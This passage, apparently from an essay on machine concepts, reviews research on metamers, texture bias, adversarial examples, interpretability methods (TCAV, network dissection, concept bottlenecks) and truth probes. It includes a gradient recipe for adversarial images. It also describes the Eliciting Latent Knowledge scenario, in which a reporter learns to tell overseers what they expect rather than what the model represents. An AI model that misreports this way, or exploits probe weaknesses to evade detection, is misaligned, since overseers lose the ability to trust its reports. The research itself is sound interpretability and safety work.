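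Agreement within the categories was much weaker. Shani and colleagues measured how similar each item's vector was to the vector for its category's name and compared the results with the human typicality ratings. The rank correlation was below 0.2 for most models, though BERT reached 0.38. So a model may group robins and penguins together as birds without placing robins nearer than penguins to "bird". This measure could miss information about typicality if a model encodes it along a direction that hardly affects overall similarity.

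Shani and colleagues also claim that the models compress information more efficiently than people do. They score a set of categories $C$ for the items $X$ with

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c \in C}\sum_{i \in c}\lVert e_i - \bar e_c\rVert^2$$

The first term is the number of bits an item's category gives about the item's identity. The second is the average squared distance between an item's vector $e_i$ and the centre of its category, $\bar e_c$. A lower total counts as more efficient, and the models' clusters always had lower totals than the human categories.

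The comparison favours the models from the start because it uses the model's own distances. Suppose a model places four animals along a line, with the whale at 0, the shark at 1, the dog at 4 and the lizard at 5. Someone who separates mammals from other animals groups the whale with the dog and the shark with the lizard. Each animal is then 2 from the centre of its group, so the second term, the mean squared distance, is 4. K-means groups the whale with the shark and the dog with the lizard, which reduces the second term to 0.25. The first term is 1 bit for both groupings, so the total is 5 for the person's grouping and 1.25 for k-means.

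K-means looks for the grouping that makes the second term small, using the same vectors that the score uses. Human categories weren't chosen this way. The result therefore shows that human categories aren't the tightest clusters in a model's vectors, but not that people compress information badly, because the calculation doesn't include how people themselves arrange whales and sharks. The human grouping isn't a mistake either, since putting whales with dogs is useful for knowing which animals suckle their young.

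### Noise that a network classifies as a horse

Ordinary pictures and words may not reveal the largest differences. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, constructed unusual stimuli to find them. They recorded a network's activity $h(x)$ at one stage for a natural picture $x$. Then they started from random noise $x'$ and adjusted its pixels step by step to reduce the distance

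$$\lVert h(x') - h(x) \rVert$$

while leaving the network's weights alone. The finished image is called a model metamer. It produces almost the same activity as the original at that stage and at every later one, so the network gives it the same category.

A good recogniser has to ignore some differences, such as the lighting or the angle from which a horse is seen. If a network ignored only what people ignore, people should recognise a horse's metamer, an image generated to produce nearly the same activations in the network as the original picture, as a horse too. Feather and colleagues asked people to sort metamers and natural pictures into 16 categories. People recognised metamers from the early stages, which closely resembled the originals. They did little better than chance (one in sixteen) on metamers from the last stages of ten standard vision networks. Many of these images looked like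 noise. The pattern was the same for metamers of speech networks and of vision networks trained without labels.

When Feather and colleagues showed one network's metamers to other networks, those networks usually failed to recognise them too, and the metamers that were hardest for people were also hardest for other networks. Much of the difference between networks and people is therefore specific to a single network rather than shared across networks. People might have similar peculiarities, but nobody can test this without access to the brain's full activity. Feather and colleagues doubt that recognition requires such peculiarities, because some changes to the networks' training and design reduced them considerably.

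Studies of what networks have in common also suggest that a dimension found in only one network is less likely to match anything in a primate's brain. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (2025) examined more than 200,000 dimensions from networks of varied design and found that some, including ones related to meaning, recur across architectures and tasks. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (2026) compared 162 models and found that those with more of the widely shared dimensions better predicted activity in the macaque visual cortex, with a correlation of 0.74.

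If a network classifies noise as a horse, its designers would call that an error. The training objective doesn't determine whether this is an error, because nothing like that image occurred in training. A teleosemanticist can still call it a mistake if the network responds to noise, as it does to cows at dusk, only as a side effect of learning to detect horses.

### Texture bias from 2018 to 2026

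In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made images that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as an aeroplane's shape with a clock's texture. People mostly identified these images by shape, while convolutional networks (which apply the same small filters all over a picture) mostly identified them by texture when trained on ImageNet. Researchers took this to mean that such networks are biased towards texture, which is now the best-known claim about how networks and people differ.

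In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) found three problems with the test. The "texture" often included contours and parts of the second object. It also filled the background, so it covered more of the picture than the shape did. And people answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

Their own test removes one kind of information at a time and measures how much accuracy is left. Cutting a picture into nine squares and shuffling them destroys the overall outline. Shuffling 36 smaller squares also breaks up parts such as wheels and ears. A filter that smooths surfaces but keeps most edges reduces texture. Twenty people and a range of networks sorted the pictures into 16 categories.

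| Share of original accuracy kept | Nine squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% |

When ResNet50, a convolutional network, had basic training, losing local shape hurt its performance far more than losing texture did. A better training procedure more than doubled the accuracy the network kept with 36 squares shuffled, and CLIP's results nearly matched those of people. So the 2018 finding doesn't describe a fixed property of convolutional networks.

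The new test also has weaknesses, because shuffling creates edges that no natural picture has and smoothing leaves some texture behind. A ResNet50 had also classified most of the test pictures with great confidence, so they were easy for at least one network. Bosch and colleagues (2026) still describe most classically trained vision networks as texture-biased, and attribute the difference to the networks' own Umwelt. But both positions imply that older networks depended more on small local details than people do.

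Depending on such details isn't always a mistake. Burgert and colleagues trained the same kind of network on satellite pictures and found that texture mattered much more there. They suggest this is because many of the categories, such as fields and residential areas, differ in texture rather than outline. A network that classified fields by their outlines would be closer to how people recognise horses, but it would probably classify them less accurately. In medical pictures, colour mattered more.

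Reliance on texture doesn't explain the metamers either. Feather and colleagues tested networks trained on pictures with altered textures, which makes them rely more on shape. People found these networks' metamers just as hard to recognise as those of networks trained on ordinary pictures.

### Invisible patterns that predict the right label

A metamer is an image that a network treats like a natural picture although people see a difference. An adversarial example is the reverse, a picture altered so slightly that it looks the same to people but changes the network's answer, for example from "horse" to "ship".

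The usual way to make one resembles training, except that the pixels change and the weights stay fixed. If $L(x,t)$ is the loss when the network's answer to picture $x$ is compared with a chosen wrong category $t$, the attacker repeats the step

$$x \leftarrow x - \eta\,\frac{\partial L(x,t)}{\partial x}$$

and keeps the total change within a small limit.

Many researchers at first saw such failures as defects in the networks. One early idea, which Buckner describes in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, was that networks are too sensitive to fine detail. Removing noise from a picture or rotating it defeated some attacks, but others still worked, including nonsense images and meaningless patches added to a normal picture.

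Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the altered pictures contain patterns that really do help to predict the category. Their definitions use two categories, with the label $y$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$, and treat a feature as a function $f$ that gives each picture a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is $\rho$-useful if

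$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

for some positive $\rho$, which means that its sign tends to agree with the label. It is $\gamma$-robustly useful if it remains so after the worst alteration $\delta$ from an allowed set $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

Suppose that a feature based on an animal's outline has a usefulness of 0.8, and that the allowed alterations can lower $y\,f(x)$ by at most 0.1 on any picture. Its robust usefulness is then at least 0.7. Another feature, based on a faint pattern across thousands of pixels, has a usefulness of 0.5, but small changes to all those pixels add up and can lower $y\,f(x)$ by 2. After the worst alteration, that value averages −1.5, so the feature points to the wrong category on average. Ilyas and colleagues call such a feature non-robust.

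The definitions depend on human vision only through the choice of $\Delta$, the set of allowed changes, which researchers usually limit to changes that are hard to see. A feature is non-robust if these changes can reverse it, so whether a feature counts as non-robust depends on what people can see as well as on what is in the pictures.

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, to test whether networks can learn from such patterns alone.

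1. The researchers trained a network on the photographs in the ordinary way.
2. For each training photograph, they chose a target category. In one version the choice was random. In the other it was the next category on the list, so the target for every horse was "ship".
3. They altered the photograph slightly until the network's answer moved to the target.
4. They relabelled the altered photograph with the target. To a person, the new collection looked mislabelled: pictures of horses had the label "ship".
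5. They trained a new network from scratch on this collection.
6. They tested the new network on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

The new network got 63.3% right after training on the random version and 43.7% after training on the shifted one. Guessing would have given 10%, and an ordinary network trained on the original photographs got about 95%.

The shifted version is the stronger evidence, although its accuracy is lower. With random targets, the visible animal did not predict the label, so the new network may have relied on faint traces of the target's ordinary shape that the alterations had added. Shifting the targets made the visible animal a perfect predictor of the wrong label. A network that had learned only from visible shapes would have labeled real horses as ships and got almost every test picture wrong. The new network must have learned something from the alterations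 that is also present in ordinary photographs of ships.

On this account, an altered horse picture contains a pattern typical of ship pictures but doesn't show a ship. Whether the feature that responds to the pattern is wrong depends on what it represents, as with the frog and the pellet. If it represents the pattern, as a theory like Neander's suggests, it is right, and the error occurs when later layers treat the pattern as sufficient for "ship". If it represents ships, because responding to the pattern lowered the loss only when the label was "ship", the feature itself is wrong.

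### Do the patterns exist outside the classifier?

The experiment shows that the patterns predict labels for networks trained to predict labels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) tested whether they remain useful for networks with other objectives by comparing ordinary training with three methods that need no labels. These methods train a network to respond similarly to different versions of the same picture, to fill in hidden parts of a picture, or to remove noise. Non-robust features were useful under ordinary training but largely useless under the other three methods, while robust features transferred well. The paper concludes that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

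That is good evidence against treating these patterns as general-purpose knowledge about the visual world, but it doesn't prove that they are unreal. Training a network to fill in missing patches doesn't specifically reward keeping a faint pattern that distinguishes ships from horses, even if every ship has it. Training without labels may therefore miss some real differences between classes.

Another proposal puts the cause in how a network stores its features. If the superposition hypothesis is right, the directions in a layer overlap a little, so activity along one leaks slightly into others. Suppose that fifty other features each overlap with the horse direction by 0.1. If an attacker raises all fifty by 0.1, the reading along the horse direction rises by

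$$50 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.5$$

None of the fifty has changed much, and the picture looks no more like a horse. But if a real horse gives a reading of 1, the network's reading is now halfway to 1.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that, in very small networks, vulnerability to adversarial attack rose with the number of features per dimension. It was tentative about extending the result to practical networks. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition may be a major cause of this vulnerability, or even the main one. In small networks, they found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and that changing robustness changed superposition. In ResNet18, a real image network, they report only the second effect, using training on adversarial examples to make the network more robust. That training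 could have changed robustness and superposition separately. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) defends a similar explanation using small synthetic networks and public datasets.

Interference alone does not easily explain the relabelling experiment. If the alteration only caused leakage inside the first network, it is unclear why a second network trained on the altered images should recognise unaltered ships. *Toy Models of Superposition* suggests that interference could arguably explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, but that would not by itself explain how a network learns to recognise real ships from them.

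The two explanations may apply to different adversarial examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use predictive but fragile features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights without adding or removing any feature of the data. If that is right, some adversarial examples are mistakes about real patterns and others are only failures of the network.

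Buckner considers another possibility, that some of the patterns are artefacts, like lens flare in a photograph. The bright spots come from light reflecting inside the lens, so it would be a mistake to take them for objects in the scene, but someone who understood lenses could use them to work out where the sun was. Similarly, a pattern that arises from how a network processes pictures might help to predict a category without being a property of the things in that category.

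### Shortcut, artefact or unnamed regularity?

When a network relies on a distinction that people don't recognise, there are at least three possibilities. The distinction may be a shortcut, like the agency's tag in the horse pictures, which predicts the category in the training data but fails elsewhere. It may be an artefact of processing, or it may be a real regularity that people have no concept for, perhaps because nothing they sensed or measured gave them a reason to form one.

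Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, calls the last possibility the "Actually Smart Hans Problem". Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from his questioner, and researchers now use his name for networks that succeed by shortcuts. In Boge's opposite case, a network predicts well because it has learned a feature that generalises well, but nobody has the concept needed to understand the feature or even identify it.

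His first example of a scientific network is AlphaFold2, which predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. In a 2020 contest, its predictions were as accurate as laboratory measurements for two thirds of the test proteins. Earlier that year, a staff member of the protein-folding project Foldit had said that AlphaFold improved predictions without directly improving anyone's understanding of how sequence relates to structure. Such success makes it plausible that a network has found a regularity people haven't named, but doesn't establish that it has. AlphaFold2's designers supplied it with information about evolution and physical forces that biologists already understood, and it might be accurate because it combines these familiar facts unusually well.

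Boge calls the features of such networks "functional concept proxies", inner structures that serve some of the functions of concepts but fail in ways that concepts wouldn't. He is cautious about crediting networks with concepts themselves. He draws on research with Alex, a parrot that could answer whether two objects differed in colour, shape or material, even if it had never seen them before. On the account he uses, having a concept of a colour requires at least one contrasting colour and a pair of contrasting properties of another kind, such as two shapes, to combine with the colours. It also requires being able to represent the colour when it isn't in view. The weaker notion of a proxy is enough for judging whether a network is mistaken, because a network can track a real regularity without being able to think about it when it is absent.

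Two tests together come close to separating the three possibilities, though no single test does. One is to run the same network on data from an independent source, such as pictures from other cameras and agencies. The other is to train a different kind of network on the original data.

| What the network relies on | Same network, data from elsewhere | Different kind of network, original data |
|---|---|---|
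| Shortcut | The feature stops predicting the category | Often learns the same shortcut |
| Artefact of processing | The response continues and may even stay predictive | Usually lacks the response |
| Real regularity without a human concept | The feature still predicts the category | Can learn it, if its task gives it a reason to |

By these tests, the evidence about non-robust features is incomplete. They are unlikely to all be quirks of one network, since in the relabelling experiment a second network found the patterns in unaltered photographs. But the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, so the way the pictures were gathered or compressed could have produced the patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* varied the training method, and its negative result makes it more likely that the features are shortcuts than regularities of general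 importance. Testing the same features on ships photographed with different equipment would be more informative.

The second test also has a weakness, because different networks may share an artefact. Networks that all use small filters, or that all shrink their pictures in the same way, might agree on a pattern for that reason. A stronger check would be to describe the pattern precisely enough to measure it in new pictures without using a network, and then find out what produces it. A pattern in medical scans, for example, might be traced to a change in the tissue or to the scanner. This check would not show whether people could learn to see the pattern themselves.

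Even with all this evidence, whether a cue is a shortcut or a real regularity would depend on how widely it has to hold. The tag predicts "horse" reliably as long as that agency labels its horse pictures and nothing else. A horse's outline is a much better guide, but it fails for a statue of a horse. Every cue fails somewhere, so when researchers call one a shortcut, they are judging that it fails within the range of cases the network is supposed to handle, which is set by the designers' purpose rather than by the pictures.

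## How can one test whether a network uses a human concept?

Researchers can also start with a human concept, such as "striped", collect examples of it and look for a matching pattern in the network's activity. Studies of metamers and adversarial examples work in the opposite direction.

A match between a network's activity and a human concept can show that the concept is present, meaning that a classifier can read it off the activity, but not that the network uses it. Some methods test for sensitivity, which falls between presence and use. A network is sensitive to a concept if a small push to its activity along the concept's direction would change the output. But even if a network is sensitive to stripes, for example, the stripes in real pictures may never cause such a push.

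### Units and outlined objects

Network dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, looks for concepts in single units. It needs pictures in which people have outlined and named things such as objects, parts and textures. In a convolutional network, each filter counts as one unit and has a separate activation at each place in the picture, so its strongest activations mark out an area. The method compares this area $A$ with the area $B$ that people outlined for a concept:

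$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The score, called intersection over union, is 1 if the areas coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. A unit gets the concept's name if its score is above 0.04.

*Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) describes a network trained to recognise scenes that seemed to have learned the concept "airplane", which helps it recognise airfields and hangars, although nobody had trained it to name aeroplanes. But the threshold for matching a unit to a concept is low. Two areas of 100 squares each pass if they share 8 squares, because the overlap is then 8 of the 192 squares they cover together, or about 0.042. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) reports that the best examples reach an overlap of only about 0.3, and that in one network up to 37 units matched "airplane".

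A unit can have a low score for a concept and still be related to it. For example, a unit that responds to tail fins would overlap only slightly with whole aeroplanes, so the label "airplane" would be too broad. The method is also limited to a fixed list of names. Räz points out that a network may respond to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where a person sees a plane.

Overlap doesn't show what a unit does either. In a follow-up study, removing units lowered accuracy on individual categories by about 8% on average, according to Freiesleben, and by 50% in one extreme case. He infers that removing all 37 "airplane" units would probably do little harm. That doesn't follow, because if any one of the 37 is enough to recognise an aeroplane, removing them all would do great harm even though removing one does none.

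### Testing with concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, look for a direction instead of a unit. In their method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a user defines a concept by supplying examples, sometimes as few as 30 pictures. To test whether "striped" matters to a network's answer "zebra", a researcher takes these steps.

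1. Collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, and record the network's activity in one layer for each.
2. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activity.
3. Take the vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing to the striped side, and scale it to length 1. This is the concept activation vector, $v$.
4. For each photograph of a zebra, calculate how fast the score for "zebra" would change if the activity moved along $v$.
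5. Report the share of zebra photographs for which the score would rise.

The quantity in step 4 is a directional derivative. If $f(x)$ is the layer's activity for photograph $x$ and $h$ is the "zebra" score as a function of that activity, then

$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$$

The gradient $\nabla h$ lists how fast the score rises with each unit's activation. Suppose the layer has three units and the "striped" direction is $v = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$. For one zebra image, the gradient is $(2, 1, -0.5)$ and its dot product with $v$ is $1.2 + 0 - 0.4 = 0.8$, so a small step towards "striped" would raise the score. For another, the gradient is $(0.5, 3, -1)$ and the dot product is $0.3 + 0 - 0.8 = -0.5$, so the same step would lower the score. The gradients differ because the later layers are not linear.

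If the derivative is positive for 85 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.85. This score depends only on the signs of the derivatives. If those 85 derivatives were all 0.01 and the other 15 were all −2, a step along $v$ would lower the "zebra" score on average, but the TCAV score would still be 0.85. Kim and colleagues note that a measure could also include the size of the derivatives.

A single score means little without a control, because two random sets of photographs also yield a vector. The gradients for zebras tend to point in similar directions, so a random vector that points roughly the same way can have a positive dot product with nearly all of them. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with new random photographs, typically 500 times. Here are invented results from five runs for "striped" and five for a random concept.

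| TCAV score | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped against random | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Random against random | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.51 |

A t-test then checks whether the mean $m$ differs from 0.5 by more than the variation between runs would explain. With $n$ runs and a standard deviation of $s$,

$$t = \frac{m - 0.5}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

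The $t$ statistic is about 20 for "striped" and less than 0.1 for the random concept. With five runs, a value above about 2.8 would be significant at the usual 5% level, so the researcher keeps "striped" and discards the other. The effect can be trivial even when the result is significant. For example, over 500 runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, a mean of 0.52 would give a $t$ of about 4.5.

In two widely used image networks, Kim and colleagues found that "red" mattered for fire engines, "striped" for zebras and "female" for aprons, although none of these concepts was among the networks' categories. To check the method, they trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, and varied how often the caption was right. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions showed how much it relied on the object. The TCAV scores closely tracked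 this accuracy for cabs and cucumbers. The researchers also showed fifty people saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influence a network's answer, and asked whether the image or the caption mattered more to the network. People answered correctly only 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

TCAV gave a more practical result on a medical network that graded eye damage from diabetes on a five-point scale. The network's "mild" grade was sensitive to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade. This is a plausible reason why the network often graded mild cases as moderate, a known error.

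### When the examples decide the answer

The control in TCAV changes the random photographs but keeps the same examples of the concept, so it can't detect a fault in those examples. Freiesleben imagines a set in which the basketballs are the only orange things. The vector for "basketball" could then represent "orange" instead.

The agency's tagged pictures show how this could mislead a researcher. Suppose that a layer represents the animal along a direction $a$ and the tag along a direction $t$, at right angles to each other. The researcher's examples of horses all have the tag, and the classifier finds

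$$v_{\text{horse}} = 0.8a + 0.6t$$

Suppose also that later layers ignore the animal, so the gradient of the "horse" score is $t$. The derivative is then 0.6 for every horse picture, and the TCAV score is 1. Repeating the test with new random pictures would give the same result as long as few of them had tags. The output seems sensitive to "horse" although it depends only on the tag.

Better counterexamples, such as tagged cars, would help. Kim and colleagues describe a version of TCAV in which the classifier separates one concept from related ones, such as striped things from dotted and meshed ones. But the researcher has to think of the competing concept first. Joshi and colleagues note more generally that if two properties always change together in the available data, no analysis of those data can separate them.

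Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured how much the choice of examples matters in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They explained the same scene-recognition network with two public collections of labelled photographs. Network dissection gave 60 of 123 units very different names depending on the collection. One unit was named "pool-table" with one collection and "horse" with the other. For TCAV, they compared the vectors from the two collections for each of 32 concepts. The average cosine similarity was about 0.08, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles.

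Yet the vectors did well on their own collections, with an average AUROC of about 0.9. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect, and 0 means every positive example scores below every negative one.

A low cosine similarity between two classifiers' weights may exaggerate how much they disagree. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary cosine similarity between probes in language models predicted only moderately well whether a probe would work on another dataset ($R^2 = 0.56$). A version that gives more weight to directions along which the activity varies more predicted this almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.98$). For example, two classifiers with the weights $(1, 5)$ and $(1, -5)$ have a cosine similarity of −0.92, but they sort nearly all pictures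 alike if the second unit's activation hardly ever changes.

This solves the problem for the classifiers but not for TCAV. If the gradient of the class score is $(1, 1)$, its product with the first vector is $1 + 5 = 6$ and with the second is $1 - 5 = -4$. Both vectors classify the same pictures as striped, but they give opposite answers about whether stripes raise the score, because TCAV measures the effect of a step that real pictures might never produce. Ramaswamy and colleagues did not test whether this happened in their network, but this example shows why finding a concept is not enough to measure its influence.

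Concepts can also be harder for a network to learn than the categories they are supposed to explain. Ramaswamy and colleagues found, for example, that "toilet", "shower" and "bathtub" were all harder to learn than "bathroom", so it is doubtful that the network recognises a bathroom by first recognising a bathtub.

A linear classifier can miss a concept that a layer encodes. Suppose a layer encodes "striped" by having exactly one of two units active. Striped pictures give $(1, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$, and plain ones give $(0, 0)$ or $(1, 1)$. No straight line separates the two groups, so the concept seems absent. A more flexible classifier would find it, but a sufficiently flexible one could also find stripes in the raw pixels, just as it could in the signals from the retina.

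### Networks that must answer through named concepts

Instead of searching for concepts after training, developers can build them in. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) proposed this in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. One part of the network turns a picture into scores for named concepts, and a second part predicts the category from these scores alone:

$$x \;\longrightarrow\; \hat c = g(x) \;\longrightarrow\; \hat y = f(\hat c)$$

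Developers need training pictures labeled with concepts as well as categories. One form of training minimizes the category and concept errors together, $L = L_{\text{category}} + \lambda L_{\text{concepts}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the concept error. After training, a user can correct a mistaken concept score and see how the answer changes.

The second part receives only the scores, so the answer must depend on them. But a score can carry information beyond the concept it is named for, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the only concept is "striped" and the categories are zebra, horse and cow. If the scores were always 0 or 1, horses and cows would both get 0, and the second part could only guess between them. But the network produces numbers in between, and might give zebras 0.95, horses 0.10 and cows 0.02. The second part can then tell a horse from a cow, even though every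 score is on the correct side of 0.5.

Training encourages this leakage. Giving horses a "striped" score of 0.10 and cows 0.02, instead of zero for both, adds about 0.06 to the concept loss, averaged over the two animals. Guessing between the two categories gives a classification loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.69, and the leaked information can remove nearly all of it. With $\lambda = 1$, this reduction is much larger than the added concept loss. If a user then corrects a horse's "striped" score from 0.10 to 0, the network may classify the horse as a cow.

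Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 removes this kind of leakage, and a drop in accuracy after rounding suggests that the network had relied on it. If the first part is trained without reference to the categories, training no longer rewards leakage, but the scores could still differ slightly between horses and cows by accident. Adding more concepts reduces how much leakage can improve accuracy, but makes the network harder to follow. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested 125 people, who recognised 72% of the concepts in a picture when they had 8 to consider and 57% when they had 32. Most preferred no more than 32.

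| Method | What a good result supports | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Network dissection | Presence in a single unit | The unit responds to something else in the same area |
| Linear probe | Presence in a layer, in linear form | It reads a correlated concept, or misses a non-linear one |
| TCAV | Sensitivity to a small step along the vector | The vector mixes concepts, or the step is one that real inputs never produce |
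| Removing a concept's direction | Causal use on the inputs tested | The removal takes other information with it, or a second route hides the effect |
| Concept bottleneck | Causal use of the named score | The score carries more than its name covers |

### Two verdicts on human concepts in networks

Räz uses an undemanding standard, by which a network has a concept if it has certain abilities, even without a mind. He distinguishes the things a concept applies to from its meaning, which includes its relations to other concepts. For example, a cat is an animal and usually has fur. He thinks networks learn some of these relations. A network that sorts animals may learn "fur" and "paw" because they help it recognize both cats and dogs.

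But he considers current methods unreliable for finding which concepts a network has learned. They all depend on a person specifying or recognising a concept from a limited set of examples, which always fits more than one meaning. He recommends combining methods with different weaknesses and testing them on artificial pictures with every part labelled. If TCAV and a method that generates pictures to excite a unit both point to "fur", that is better evidence than either alone. The two are not fully independent, though, because the same person may choose the examples for TCAV and name the generated pictures.

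Freiesleben says that part of a network represents a concept only if it becomes active when the concept applies and removing or changing it takes away what the concept contributes to the network's predictions. He concludes that networks probably learn both human concepts and others. People can reuse trained networks for new tasks, which suggests that the networks have learned general patterns, and TCAV results suggest that some of these are human concepts. Ilyas and colleagues found predictive patterns that people can't see, which suggests that others are not. Freiesleben speculates that the useful concepts people don't use far outnumber the ones they do.

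Freiesleben doubts that single units represent human concepts, partly because discouraging units from specialising in one category can improve a network's performance. He counts Räz among those who find the evidence for single units compelling, but Räz writes that networks spread concepts over many units and perhaps several layers. So they agree on more than Freiesleben suggests. Freiesleben's second condition is the more useful of their proposals, because researchers can test it without relying on how convincing a gallery looks.

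### The search for truth without labels

Truth is harder to test for than "striped", because a direction that separates true statements from false ones may only track what people usually write, as the example of the bull suggests. If a direction for truth itself exists, researchers could use it to detect when a model gives an answer that its activity represents as false.

Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find such a direction without telling the probe which statements are true. They relied on a logical property of truth, that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false. For each question, such as "Is Paris in France?", they recorded the model's activity for the answer "yes", $x^+$, and for the answer "no", $x^-$. They adjusted the two sets so that the probe couldn't simply read the last word.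 They then trained a probe $p$, which outputs a number between 0 and 1, to reduce

$$\big(p(x^+) + p(x^-) - 1\big)^2 + \min\big(p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\big)^2$$

The first term of the loss is zero if the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second term rules out the easy solution of always answering 0.5. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, two outputs of 0.5 give 0.25, and two outputs of 0.9 give 1.45. The probe sorts the answers into two groups, but the researcher still has to find out which group is the true one.

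Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probes were on average about four percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly. This was promising because the probes were trained without human labels.

But Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that many properties besides truth meet the same condition. Any rule that divides questions into two groups, such as whether they mention a horse, can define a probe with a loss of exactly zero. This probe gives "yes" a 1 and "no" a 0 when the question mentions a horse, and does the reverse otherwise, so its outputs don't depend on which answer is correct.

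A linear probe might be unable to implement most such rules, so the proof alone doesn't show that the method fails in practice. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested the method on prompts with added distractions. When they added the word "banana" to half the prompts and "shed" to the rest, the probes often learned to detect which word was present instead of which answer was right. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes often tracked her opinion. The method finds a prominent property that behaves consistently, which may not be truth if other properties are also prominent in the prompts.

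*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2024) tested probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained with labels, and found that probes trained on plain statements failed on the negated versions. A probe for truth should handle "Paris is not in France" as easily as "Paris is in France". The paper also argued that properties such as being widely believed are nearly as consistent as truth, so one can't tell from a low loss which of them a probe has found.

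### The human simulator

Labels don't solve the problem, as Christiano, Cotra and Xu argued in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the camera will show. A thief could steal the diamond and fool the camera. The AI's internal activity may contain the information that the diamond is gone. Its owners want to train a second system, the reporter, to answer questions from that activity.

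The owners train the reporter on cases in which people can tell what happened. One possible result is a direct translator, which reports what the AI's activity indicates about the diamond. Another is a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the camera would believe and reports that. The two agree on every case that people label correctly. They disagree when the camera shows a diamond that isn't there, but the owners have no correct labels for such cases.

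Mistakes in the labels make this problem worse. If people mislabel 20 of 1,000 training cases, a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and a perfect direct translator matches only 980, so training would favour the simulator. The same problem applies to truth probes for language models.

### How far truth probes generalise

One can test what a probe has learned by trying it on statements unlike those it was trained on. Results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that not every language model has a consistent truth direction, that more capable models are more likely to have one, and that probes for it generalise well.

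In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four models with between 2 and 9 billion weights. In the model they studied most closely, which has 32 layers, a probe trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect from layer 4 onward. On negated sentences, the same probe scored false sentences above true ones almost every time in layers 4 to 10 (AUROC near 0). In the middle layers, it was right about both kinds of sentence.

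The probe in the early layers behaves as if it detected only whether a city and a country belong together. Such a probe would label both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true. So an earlier failure on negated statements may be partly due to the layer a researcher chose.

The probes also did badly when the model had to keep track of intermediate results. A probe trained on simple facts about cities did well on pairs of facts, but not on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, close to chance. One trained on lists of five reached 0.82, so the information was there, but along a different direction. Asking the model whether a statement was correct also changed the directions, which for simple facts were almost at right angles to those found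 without the question.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether probes fail because of the probes themselves or because the model's information is poor. They changed the wording of statements and trained a new probe on the changed statements. If the new probe also fails, the problem is not merely that the old one learned the wrong direction. Typing errors, unusual word order and translation all made true and false statements harder to separate, but negation did not, at least for their non-linear probes. Levinstein and Herrmann's result therefore seems to come from the trained probe and not from a lack of information about negated statements.

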